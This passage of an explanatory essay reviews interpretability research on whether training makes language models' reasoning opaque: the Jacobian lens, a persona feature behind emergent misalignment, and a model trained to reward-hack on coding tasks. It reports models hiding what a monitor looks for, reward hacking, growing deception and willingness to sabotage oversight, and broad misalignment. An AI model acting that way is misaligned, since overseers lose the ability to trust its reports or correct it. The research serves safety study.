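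Astra's design is another possible cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. If models do more of their reasoning in activations, overseers will depend more on reading them.

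### Why text is only a proxy

A model's text can be odd even when the concepts behind it are ordinary. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the peculiar style that users of Anthropic's models call Claudish: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge changes to the code. They also cite an experiment in which researchers prompted language models to compress text into a form that other language models could read but people could not. The researchers did not change any weights, so illegible text doesn't necessarily mean that training has altered a model's features.

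Fluent text can also omit what produced an answer, as in Astra's health test. Outcome-based training does little to prevent this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that no program can mechanically check reasoning written in ordinary language, so developers rarely test directly whether it is valid. Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can make the problem worse, since the model may learn to withhold what the monitor is meant to detect.

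### Words in the middle of a model

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to read some of what a model has in its activations but does not write. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduce the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in that layer's activations h_ℓ would change the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

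J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Applying the model's usual output step to J_ℓ h_ℓ then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The top tokens are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Averaging picks out concepts the model is ready to mention in general, even if it never mentions them in the present conversation.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the finished model built on it. In one prompt, a user says they have taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and all their pain is gone. Midway through that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished model, but "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. At a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the finished model's words changed to "safely", "safe" and "maximum", while the base model's stayed the same. Both models gave similar replies, but the finished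 model had begun to represent the assistant's assessment while it was still processing the user's message.

Another experiment forced each model to begin its answer by choosing an option. When the choice went against the finished model's preference, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in its activations, much more so than in the base model's. The finished model's answer almost never included this objection, and in 88 per cent of cases it argued for the option the model had not preferred.

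These changes are drift in a narrow sense, since the same words produce different activations before and after training. But the activations moved towards concepts with ordinary names, so the changes do not support the fear that training makes a model unreadable. The comparison also does not isolate reinforcement learning, because it covers everything the company did after pretraining, which may include a good deal of imitation.

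The lens is also likely to make models look more readable than they are. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so everything it finds appears in existing vocabulary. A concept nobody has named might show up as unrelated tokens or not at all. Most of a model's features also lie outside the part of its activations that the lens covers. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens, and they do not know whether the cause was noise, concepts without one-token names or meaningful content they failed to recognise. They did not count how often this happened. If the share of such positions rose during reinforcement learning, that would be much better evidence of drift than any of the examples above.

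### Bad advice and a toxic persona

Training may teach a model to behave badly through a feature the model already had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that learn one kind of bad behaviour and then behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of wrong advice in a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user later asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

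To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining text. From its 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the fine-tuning, then narrowed these to the 10 that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most effective one corresponded to a toxic persona, a kind of character found in the model's training text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. The feature was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined.

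A feature learned in pretraining accounts for much of what the training changed, which counts against drift for this behaviour. The result does not show that different models converge on the same persona, because the feature analysis covered only versions of one model. The method could also miss anything new, since an autoencoder trained on pretraining text describes activations using the features it learned there, and whatever does not fit ends up in its reconstruction error. The interventions are therefore more convincing than the list of features, because they show that a feature learned in pretraining affects the new behaviour.

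The feature evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what reward does. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model again became broadly misaligned, and its chains of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or characters such as AntiGPT. A grader's score was enough to cause this, though it carries far less information than thousands of written examples, and they took this as a sign that reward was drawing on a representation the model already had. Their interpretation fits the estimate of how little information reward supplies, but they based it on the model's behaviour and text, not its features.

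Exploiting a badly designed reward is a more realistic case than being deliberately rewarded for bad advice, and the pattern was weaker there. A model fine-tuned on attempts that cheated at real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Learning to cheat this way may therefore not always make a model take on a whole new character.

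### Reward hacking before and after reward

A comparison by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to separating the stages of training. They examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2025 to study reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model first learned from synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. It was then trained by reinforcement learning in real coding environments, where it cheated on many tasks and became misaligned in ways that nobody had directly trained. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in conversation, but not in longer coding tasks.

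Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to four versions of the model: a clean baseline, the model after the documents, the model after coding rewards and the model after safety training. They used 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "fraud" ranked among the top ten when the model started its reply with "I". For a request to write a function that checks whether a credit-card number is valid, the baseline's activations suggested words such as "code" and "request", while the other three versions' activations suggested "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

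The words were already prominent after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Coding rewards made them more prominent, and safety training then made them somewhat less so. In this model, reward strengthened a recognisable concept rather than replacing it with a private one. This favours inheritance over drift and agrees with the crosscoder comparisons, in which reinforcement learning left most features in place.

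The order of training limits how far the result extends. The model had read documents describing cheating in plain language before it was rewarded for cheating, so it already had an obvious human concept for the behaviour. A model that discovered a flaw for itself, as the agent in CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, might not use the concept of cheating. The researchers also chose the list of deception words in advance, so their count would have missed any strategy that the model represented in other terms.
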